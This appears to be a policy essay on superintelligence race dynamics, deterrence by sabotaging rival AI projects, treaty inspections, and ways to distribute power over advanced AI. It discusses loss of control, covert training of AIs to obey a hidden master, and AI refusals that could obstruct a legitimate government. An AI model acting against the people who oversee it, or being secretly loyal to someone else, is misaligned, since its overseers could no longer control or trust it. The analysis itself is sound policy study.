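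Suppose country A is building a superintelligence and country B is deciding whether to bomb A's data centres. B values life as it is now at 100 and life under A's rule at 0. Bombing would stop the project, with an 80% chance that the fighting would end there, which B values at 90, and a 20% chance of all-out war, which B values at −100.

- **Bombing** is worth 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × (−100) = 52 to B.
- **Waiting** is worth 100 × (1 − p), where p is B's estimate of the chance that A's project will succeed.

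B expects to do better by attacking if it thinks p is above 48%. At 60%, for example, waiting is worth only 40. If A's project could never have worked, B would have kept the full 100 by waiting, and its attack risked a world war without any benefit. A may also see the attack coming and strike first, which gives B another reason to hurry.

An effective ban would lower p, because inspectors could show B that A was not building superintelligence. But if people suspected the ban was failing, it might be more dangerous than an open race, since B would not know how close a hidden project was to success. The treaty's rules for attacks, set in advance, are meant to manage this risk, but a nuclear power that had not signed would have no obligation to accept an attack.

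Miller's preferred world, in which power is dispersed, also offers some protection, because it can remove the motive for a first strike even when the danger of a singleton remains high. Suppose B has nine rivals, each with a 6% chance of becoming dominant. The total danger is 54%, more than enough to justify an attack in the two-country example. But bombing one rival would remove only 6 percentage points of that danger while still risking all-out war, so B has no good target.

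In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) consider the risks that a race leads to war, that a rival wins it, and that people lose control of the AI. They accept that fears of a disarming attack may be exaggerated, and cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligence. But they argue that even unjustified fears could make governments quick to attack in a crisis.

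AI could make such mistakes more likely. Governments can count a rival's missiles but cannot reliably measure its AI, so two countries might both expect to win a war. They might also let machines make launch decisions to save time. Rendall and his co-authors do not think China is yet set on racing to superintelligence, and they urge the United States not to provoke it into a race.

### Deterrence by sabotage

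Even without a treaty, the threat of attack might also prevent a race. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with the mutual assured destruction that restrained nuclear powers. A state that tried to gain control of the world through AI would expect its rivals to wreck the project. They could begin with spying and hidden sabotage, such as corrupting the training data, then move to open cyberattacks and finally to missiles.

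A state could try to protect its data centre by burying it. Hendrycks and his co-authors estimate that this would take three to five times as long as usual to build and cost several hundred billion dollars in total. Insiders and hackers could still damage the data centre. They therefore think the leading powers are already close to a stand-off, and that governments should make it safer by explaining what would provoke them and building data centres far from cities.

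*Superintelligence Strategy* rejects a voluntary moratorium because armies want exactly the abilities that would trigger one, such as skill at hacking, and because without inspections each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. This is a reasonable criticism of a voluntary pause, but MIRI's proposed treaty includes inspections and, as a last resort, bombing. Both plans rely on force against dangerous projects, but under MIRI's treaty governments would agree in advance on what was forbidden.

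Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy tests the theory by imagining that the United States leads and China has to respond. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, gives rough probabilities for three claims, each assuming the ones before it:

| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone gets superintelligence | 70% |
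| China then does enough damage to delay American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| The United States backs down instead of risking a world war | 60% |

Multiplying them gives about 25%. China might hold back because it feared retaliation or expected to catch up by copying American advances. There is also no obvious moment to act, because a country could enlarge its data centres a little at a time and never give its rival a clear reason to attack, whereas a nuclear strike is a single event. Delaney notes that unclear limits can also deter, since a country that does not know what will provoke an attack may stay well short of it.

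Barnett and Scher doubt that a stand-off based on the threat of sabotage would be stable. Security at AI projects would have to be good enough to stop terrorists from stealing the models but poor enough for rival governments to see inside and interfere. As with a ban, if one state found a way to hide its work, its rivals might slow down because they believed nobody was ahead.

### When holding back is in a state's interest

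People who think a ban is hopeless often describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that it is a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back if it could count on the other to do the same. They illustrate this with the following values, with A's result first:

| | B holds back | B races |
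|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If A thinks B will hold back with probability q, holding back is worth 10q to A, and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. Holding back is better as long as q is above one-ninth, or about 11%. Inspections would not have to be very reliable to give A that much confidence.

The result depends heavily on the value of winning. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, A would need to be more than 50% confident. If it were worth more than 10, A would race even if it fully trusted B, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma.

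Katzke and Futerman think winning a race to superintelligence would be worth little because of the dangers a state would face. Its rivals might attack before it finished, it might lose control of the superintelligence, and the few people in charge might overthrow its government. They direct this argument at people who want to race because superintelligence would bring military dominance. The more complete that dominance would be, the more reason rivals have to attack, and the more a state has to fear from losing control.

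They also show how a state could knowingly endanger everyone. Suppose the United States believes it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it holds back, it believes there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence and either lose control or dominate the United States. If it considers these outcomes equally bad, it will go ahead. Inspections that reduced the 20% to below 10% would reverse the decision.

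#### A model with four outcomes

A more detailed model allows one country to be ahead of the other. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, assume that each of two states either pauses or races, and that superintelligence built by a racing state has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. The states' choices depend on four things:

- how far ahead the leader is
- how much the winner gains over the loser, from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the winner takes everything
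- how bad a catastrophe would be, compared with a value of 1 for winning safely
- how uncertain it is who would win, and whether superintelligence is possible at all.

The two states can be in one of four situations. In "Safe Harmony", both pause because they fear a catastrophe more than defeat. In "Preemption", both race. In "Trust", each will pause if it expects the other to. In "Subversion", the leader pauses, but the state behind races because it sees a chance to overtake.

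The model's formulas show how bad a catastrophe must be before a state prefers to pause. The table lists some examples. The uncertainty is 0.1 unless the table gives another value, and the lead in the last two rows is 0.2.

| Situation | Pauses if its rival pauses | Pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Equal states, winner takes everything | Above 1.6 | Above 8.9 |
| Equal states, winner's advantage of 0.7 | Above 0.8 | Above 5.9 |
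| Equal states, winner takes everything, uncertainty of 0.2 | Above 0.8 | Above 2.2 |
| State in the lead, winner takes everything | Always | Above 1.4 |
| State behind, winner takes everything | Above 3.6 | Above 16.4 |

Equally advanced states that rate a catastrophe at 5 are in the Trust situation in the first row. They will both pause if each believes the other will, and both race if not. If one state is ahead and both rate a catastrophe at 3, the leader pauses and the other races.

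The second row complicates both sides' arguments, because states are more willing to pause when the winner gains less. Warnings that the first superintelligence will rule the world could therefore make a ban harder to agree on. If governments shared Miller's hope that power will stay divided, a pause would be easier to achieve.

Extinction would surely be more than 17 times as bad as a safe victory is good, so governments that took the 15% seriously should pause in every row. But governments act on what they believe about the risk, and Roussel and colleagues think competition still dominates. They point to expert warnings, opinion polls and new safety institutes as signs that concern is growing, though most of that evidence dates from 2023 to 2025. President Donald Trump has since said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which suggests that worry among experts and voters has not determined American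 policy.

The model has only two states, which choose once, and the race ends as soon as either succeeds. Adding more states would probably make a pause harder to sustain. This is a problem for Miller as well as for the treaty, because with more independent AI developers, more of them would have to agree to a later ban.

### How far nuclear weapons are a precedent

Nuclear history contains evidence for both sides. It supports Miller's fear of first strikes, since some people did want to attack before a rival grew too strong. Hendrycks and his co-authors recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. In the early 1960s the US government seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. But it did not do so, and several nuclear powers have since coexisted without a world ruler.

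MIRI's draft relies on the record of international inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities with about 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. It does not rule the countries it inspects, which is evidence that an inspectorate need not grow into a world government.

The record on preventing new nuclear powers is good by ordinary standards. President John F. Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, and today nine do. Five of the nine had tested a bomb before the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. Of the other four, India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea joined but later left.

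A ban on superintelligence would have to do much better than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because one failure could be enough to create a singleton. India, Pakistan and North Korea tested their first bombs after 1970, which is roughly one new nuclear power every 18 years. If a ban failed at that rate, the chance that it had failed would pass the one-in-three level in the earlier example after about seven years. The comparison is harsh on a ban backed by force, since the treaty does not authorise members to bomb offenders. But force has not always been decisive either. The United States and Israel reportedly sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010, and still thought it necessary to bomb its nuclear sites in 2025.

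#### Chips and uranium

AI chips, like enriched uranium, are hard to make. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and two or three companies dominate the market for the special memory these chips need. Data centres with 100,000 chips are difficult to hide because they are large and use a lot of electricity. MIRI's researchers think intelligence agencies could probably find a data centre with 10,000 chips. They are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect one with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

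Inspectors also have to know what the chips are doing. Seismometers can detect a nuclear bomb test, but a data centre training a forbidden model may look much like one answering customers' questions from the outside. Closer inspection can expose military and commercial secrets. Katzke and Futerman cite research that attributes the rarity of arms control treaties to this problem. They think the largest training runs would stand out enough to make inspection tolerable, unless developers learned to spread the work across many small sites.

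The biggest difference from nuclear arms control is that research can cut the computing power needed to train an AI model of a given ability by two-thirds every year, while the uranium needed for a bomb stays about the same. If some research continued despite the ban, inspectors would have to find ever smaller groups of chips. A stolen AI model can also be copied without limit, unlike stolen uranium.

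Chips do have one advantage for inspectors, because engineers could build in locks that stop the chips from working without regular permission. MIRI's researchers cite an estimate that locks able to withstand secret tampering by governments would take two to five years to develop. They suggest requiring permission from several countries, so that a country could not leave the treaty and keep its chips running. But unless each of those countries could also refuse to shut down the others' chips, the locks would give whoever controlled them much of the power that Miller fears.

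## Ways to distribute power over advanced AI

Control of the chips is only one form of power over AI. At least six kinds can be in different hands, and spreading one of them may leave the rest where they were. Suppose a billion people use the same AI model, which belongs to one company and runs in rented data centres:

| Kind of power | What it allows | Who has it in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the model | Getting work and advice from it | A billion people |
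| The weights (trained parameters) | Copying, altering and running it without permission | The company |
| Computing hardware | Running models, or refusing to | The owner of the data centres |
| Ownership and income | Taking profits and voting on who manages the company | The shareholders |
| Command of armed force | Overruling everyone else | The government |
| Decisions about training | Settling what the model will do and whom it obeys | A few managers |

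The users may benefit greatly from the model, but they have no say in how it is run. The managers could train the next version to favour one political party, or could block a whole country from using the model, and the users could only complain or switch to a competitor.

### Chips and money in late 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% early in 2024. Google alone holds about a quarter of the AI computing power sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, and designs most of those chips itself. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips. Only three of the 60 largest AI data centres in operation or under construction in July 2026 were Chinese, according to *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026).

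The companies that own the chips often don't build the leading models. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their computing power. OpenAI used about 10–15% of the world's supply at the end of 2025, and the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half.

The two companies have since reserved much more. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), from a small website that tracks such contracts, puts the value of OpenAI's contracts at $730 billion and Anthropic's at $672 billion. These totals count contracts at their maximum value, so actual spending may be lower. But Anthropic must pay about $442 billion of its total in all but exceptional circumstances, partly to Google, one of its main competitors. Google could harm Anthropic's business, but it would risk losing a very large customer.

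AI companies' income is growing quickly enough to pay for some of this. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annual revenue rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. A newcomer would struggle to keep up with them, since Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You).

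### Government access to new models

The US government gained much more say over new models in 2026. In May, Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI agreed to let federal officials evaluate their models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). On 2 June, President Trump signed an order calling for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to models up to 30 days before release. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system, although Trump's order disclaims any licensing requirement.

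In July a CNBC report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), cited two unnamed people who said the administration had begun choosing which companies could use the newest models. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made that choice themselves. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve releases.

Under these arrangements, developers no longer decide alone, which spreads power in one sense. But the new power belongs to the president's officials, and outsiders cannot easily check how they use it. Heath argues in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) that the order relies on broad executive discretion and tries to bypass ordinary rulemaking. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of advocates asked the president in September to publish the framework. The administration was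 still refusing in early November, according to The Information's "Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework".

Eight AI companies agreed in May to put their systems on the military's classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Having eight suppliers makes it less likely that one company's hidden loyalties could affect every system. But it doesn't divide command, because all eight supply the same commander-in-chief.

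The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes how the United States has offered its allies "sovereign" AI technology while rejecting global governance. A country that ran American models in its own data centres would be harder to cut off, but American companies would still decide how to train the next ones.

### Publishing the weights

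Releasing a model's weights openly spreads its use more thoroughly than any other method, because people can keep running their copies even if the developer goes bankrupt or a government objects. The technology writer Ramez Naam prefers a world with many such models to a singleton, because he thinks plural societies have done the most for people's freedom and well-being. He thinks anyone who believes AI is an exception should have to prove it.

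A published model is much more useful to people with a lot of hardware. If a company with a million chips and a university with a hundred download the same model, the company can run 10,000 times as many copies. Both also depend on the developer to publish the next version. Forethought notes that the first project to build superintelligence might hand power back by publishing its models, but that this would be the project's own choice.

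Publishing a model's weights is also irreversible, so a developer that discovers a dangerous ability a month later can't recall the copies. Users can train away the model's refusals. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that governments can still use export controls, but only at the right chokepoints.

The US government may have trouble preventing the publication of model weights. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left it little room to do so. Nobody knows whether courts will treat weights as speech, but Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system regardless.

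### One Western project or several

Another way to keep power divided is to have several developers, even if none of them publishes its model weights. Some people favour merging the Western developers into a single project, which could pool their chips and would have no Western rival to race against. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares the two approaches on three criteria.

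Merging Western companies' AI projects would reduce racing between them, though regulation could also reduce it somewhat. Competition also gives companies reasons to find faults in each other's systems and to look more responsible than their rivals. The effect on the race with China is unclear. A merger could give the US a bigger lead, and so more time for safety work, but it might also prompt China to merge its own projects and speed up.

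A single project would be easier to secure in some ways, because it would have fewer systems to protect and more government help. But it would also be a more tempting target, and if it grew large enough, it could have more staff and buildings to protect than several smaller projects combined.

A single AI project would have no competitor able to expose its misconduct and no commercial need to sell its best models. It would probably also be closer to the government, because presidents have limited time and can supervise one project much more closely than five.

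Forethought tentatively guesses that merging would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. Its researchers put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many others do. Someone who put it at 50% might accept a higher risk of dictatorship if they thought a merger would slow the race.

Forethought's later *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, by contrast, tentatively favours a single project run by several countries over regulated private companies, while accepting that it could lead to abuse of power and less innovation. Its main reservations are that such a project would be an unusual way to govern and might make worse decisions. Sharing control among governments would at least make it harder for one president to take over.

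The design of AI projects may matter more than their number. Forethought suggests that a central project could do only the initial training and safety tests, then share models nearly as good as its best with private companies that would adapt and sell them. Alternatively, several projects could compete but need a central body's approval to train much more capable AI. A very powerful central project might ignore any such rules, but competitors are harder to ignore.

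#### Limiting the leader's advantage

Even with several AI projects, power could become concentrated if one gets far ahead. Forethought suggests outside oversight of the leading project, cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, and a requirement that it sell the weights of some models to rivals. The requirement would cover models trained with a tenth of the "effective" computing power used for its best model, a measure that also accounts for better methods.

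If the leader uses four times as much computing power each year and better methods make each operation three times as useful, its effective computing power grows twelvefold a year, and a tenfold gap equals a lead of about 11 months. The rule would have little effect on companies only weeks apart, and it would still allow a lead long enough for many of the attacks in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model. If AI research sped up a great deal, a tenfold gap would be a much shorter lead, but attacks would probably get quicker too.

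### Selling shares to the world

Even if several projects build advanced AI, a small number of people could own them all. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes letting people everywhere buy shares in the companies that build AGI. Foreign governments could invest too, even rivals of the United States, up to perhaps 20% each. The host government would set safety rules but promise not to nationalise the companies or force out foreign owners. To make that promise harder to break, a company could put some data centres abroad, where other governments could seize them in retaliation.

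Bostrom argues that property law is older and better tested than a new world body would be. Investors in other countries would also have something to lose if the project failed, so they might be less inclined to race against or sabotage it.

He compares this with an American national project using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has an equal share and 1 when one person has everything. Americans are about 4.2% of the world's population. If they shared a national project equally and nobody else had any stake, the coefficient would be about 0.96. For worldwide share ownership he estimates 0.90 to 0.92, which is only slightly more equal. Most poor people would own almost nothing under either arrangement, so he suggests that governments and charities could buy shares for them.

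Profits and votes can also go to different people. Bostrom's illustration has three classes of share, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. If a company issued 1,000 ordinary shares, 100 of the middle class and 10 of the top class, the ordinary shareholders would get 90% of the profits and 8% of the votes, while the top-class shareholders would get less than 1% of the profits and 83% of the votes. Bostrom would ideally spread both widely, but founders and governments have obvious reasons to keep the votes.

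He also leaves open whether there should be one company or several. In the one-company version, governments might restrict rivals' access to chips and let the chosen company buy its competitors. This would spread ownership by eliminating other centres of power. A very powerful company might then have little reason to respect its shareholders, whose votes count only as long as courts can enforce them.

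Bostrom describes the model as close to the status quo and offers it without great conviction, as a plan for the years before full superintelligence. The world has since moved a little closer to this model. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, in what the Associated Press called "the biggest IPO ever". The base offering, worth about $81 billion, covered only about a twentieth of the company.

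### Models that refuse and outsiders who check

A group planning to seize power would hide its plans from shareholders and regulators, who can act only on what they know. The AIs it ordered to carry out those plans would have more information. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes how the company wants the model to behave, which includes refusing to help anyone, even Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. Such refusals could serve the same purpose as refusals by the soldiers and officials whom AIs replace.

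But copies of one model are a poor substitute for a group of people. Suppose a coup needs ten officers, each of whom has a 30% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten go along is about 3%. If ten copies of one model with the same 30% chance of refusing replace them and always decide alike, the chance is 70%. Using models from several developers would restore some of the protection, unless the developers had all trained them in the same way.

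An AI model that refuses illegitimate orders leaves slightly less power with whoever commands it, but whoever controls its training can remove the refusals. The model must also judge which uses of power are legitimate. If it refused too readily, it might obstruct an elected government in a real emergency, which would give its developer a kind of veto over the state.

Outside auditors could check whether anyone has tampered with a model. They would need access to its weights, its training data and the records of who changed what. Audits would spread knowledge more than control, although a regulator could turn that knowledge into control by blocking any model that failed. The main drawbacks are delay and a greater risk of leaks, since every auditor is another person who could steal the weights. Auditors may also depend on the companies they examine, as the Hugging Face investigators depended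 on OpenAI's model.

### An AI for each person

A personal AI would serve one user, much as a lawyer serves a client. It might look for good deals, negotiate with other people's AIs and check what officials and companies tell its user. In 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, presented "personal superintelligence" as an alternative to centrally directed AI.

Giving everyone an AI loyal to them would help people who can't afford experts, but richer users would still have an advantage. A landlord who pays for 1,000 copies to prepare for a negotiation will be better prepared than a tenant who can afford only one. Users also have to trust the AI's developer, which may have its own interest in the advice, as in the 80,000 Hours story about a merger. Running a published model at home would avoid that, but the model would be weaker.

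Giving everyone a personal AI that is completely loyal to them would be dangerous, because some users are criminals. Developers would have to limit what the AI would do for its user, and whoever set the limits would have power over every user.

### What developers say about their own power

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, ranks the groups he most fears might use AI to seize power. He puts the Chinese Communist Party first, then democracies with advanced AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies, though he admits that including the last group is awkward for him. He fears that with too few "fingers on the button", a handful of people could command an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation.

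He thinks ordinary corporate governance is unlikely to be good enough for AI companies. He suggests they could publicly promise not to build weapons privately, not to let individuals use huge amounts of computing power without oversight, and not to spread propaganda through their products. Companies could easily make such promises, but outsiders would find them hard to check.

Amodei also warns that recursive self-improvement might make the leader impossible to catch. Anthropic is one of the few companies that could become that leader. In the first half of 2026, most of its $8.9 billion computing bill went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*).

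Amodei wants the democracies to be stronger than the autocracies, rather than power spread evenly around the world. He opposes selling chips to China and wants firm limits on what democracies do at home. His reason is a serious one, since a balance among several powers would not stop each from using AI to repress its own people. But his plan relies on democratic governments accepting limits just as AI makes them easier to escape.

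In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". It also promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first, and to help it instead. The second promise would reduce racing but leave one fewer independent developer. Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that open models would keep power from being concentrated in a few companies, but a year later he wrote that Meta would need to be careful about which models it published. The companies may be sincere, but these examples suggest that their principles will not disperse power much unless somebody else can enforce them.

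### Spreading the means of attack

The main objection to distributing capable AI is that some people would use it to kill. One reader replied to Naam by asking him to imagine "a wonderful diversity of nuclear, biological, and chemical weapons".

The objection is strongest against open-weight release. A company that runs its own model can refuse dangerous requests, ban users and look for suspicious patterns. Bostrom's one-in-a-million figure implies 8,000 potential attackers. If a company's safeguards stopped 99% of them, 80 would get help, whereas all 8,000 could get it if the company published the weights. Delaying publication helps only if defenders use the time to install defences, and there may be no defence against some weapons.

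Selling weights only to other AI projects would be less dangerous than releasing them to the public, since a few companies are easier to watch. Cheap access to a model that its developer still runs would be safer still, because the safeguards would stay in place. Each extra project is another place where thieves might steal weights, though Forethought thinks the US government could secure several. Personal AIs carry the same risk as the models they run on.

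Shared ownership, refusals, audits and political control over training largely avoid the problem, because they give nobody a new weapon. With political control, a country could keep only a few of the most powerful AIs and let its legislature, rather than its president or a company, decide what they are for. The case for keeping only a few is that dispersed defences would have to work against every cheap weapon a superintelligence could design, and a published model could never be recalled.

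Such control is hard to maintain. A legislature can stop a project only while soldiers and officials would enforce its orders. It would need to establish its authority before AIs could replace these people, and have enough independent experts to notice if a project was secretly training its AIs to obey someone else.
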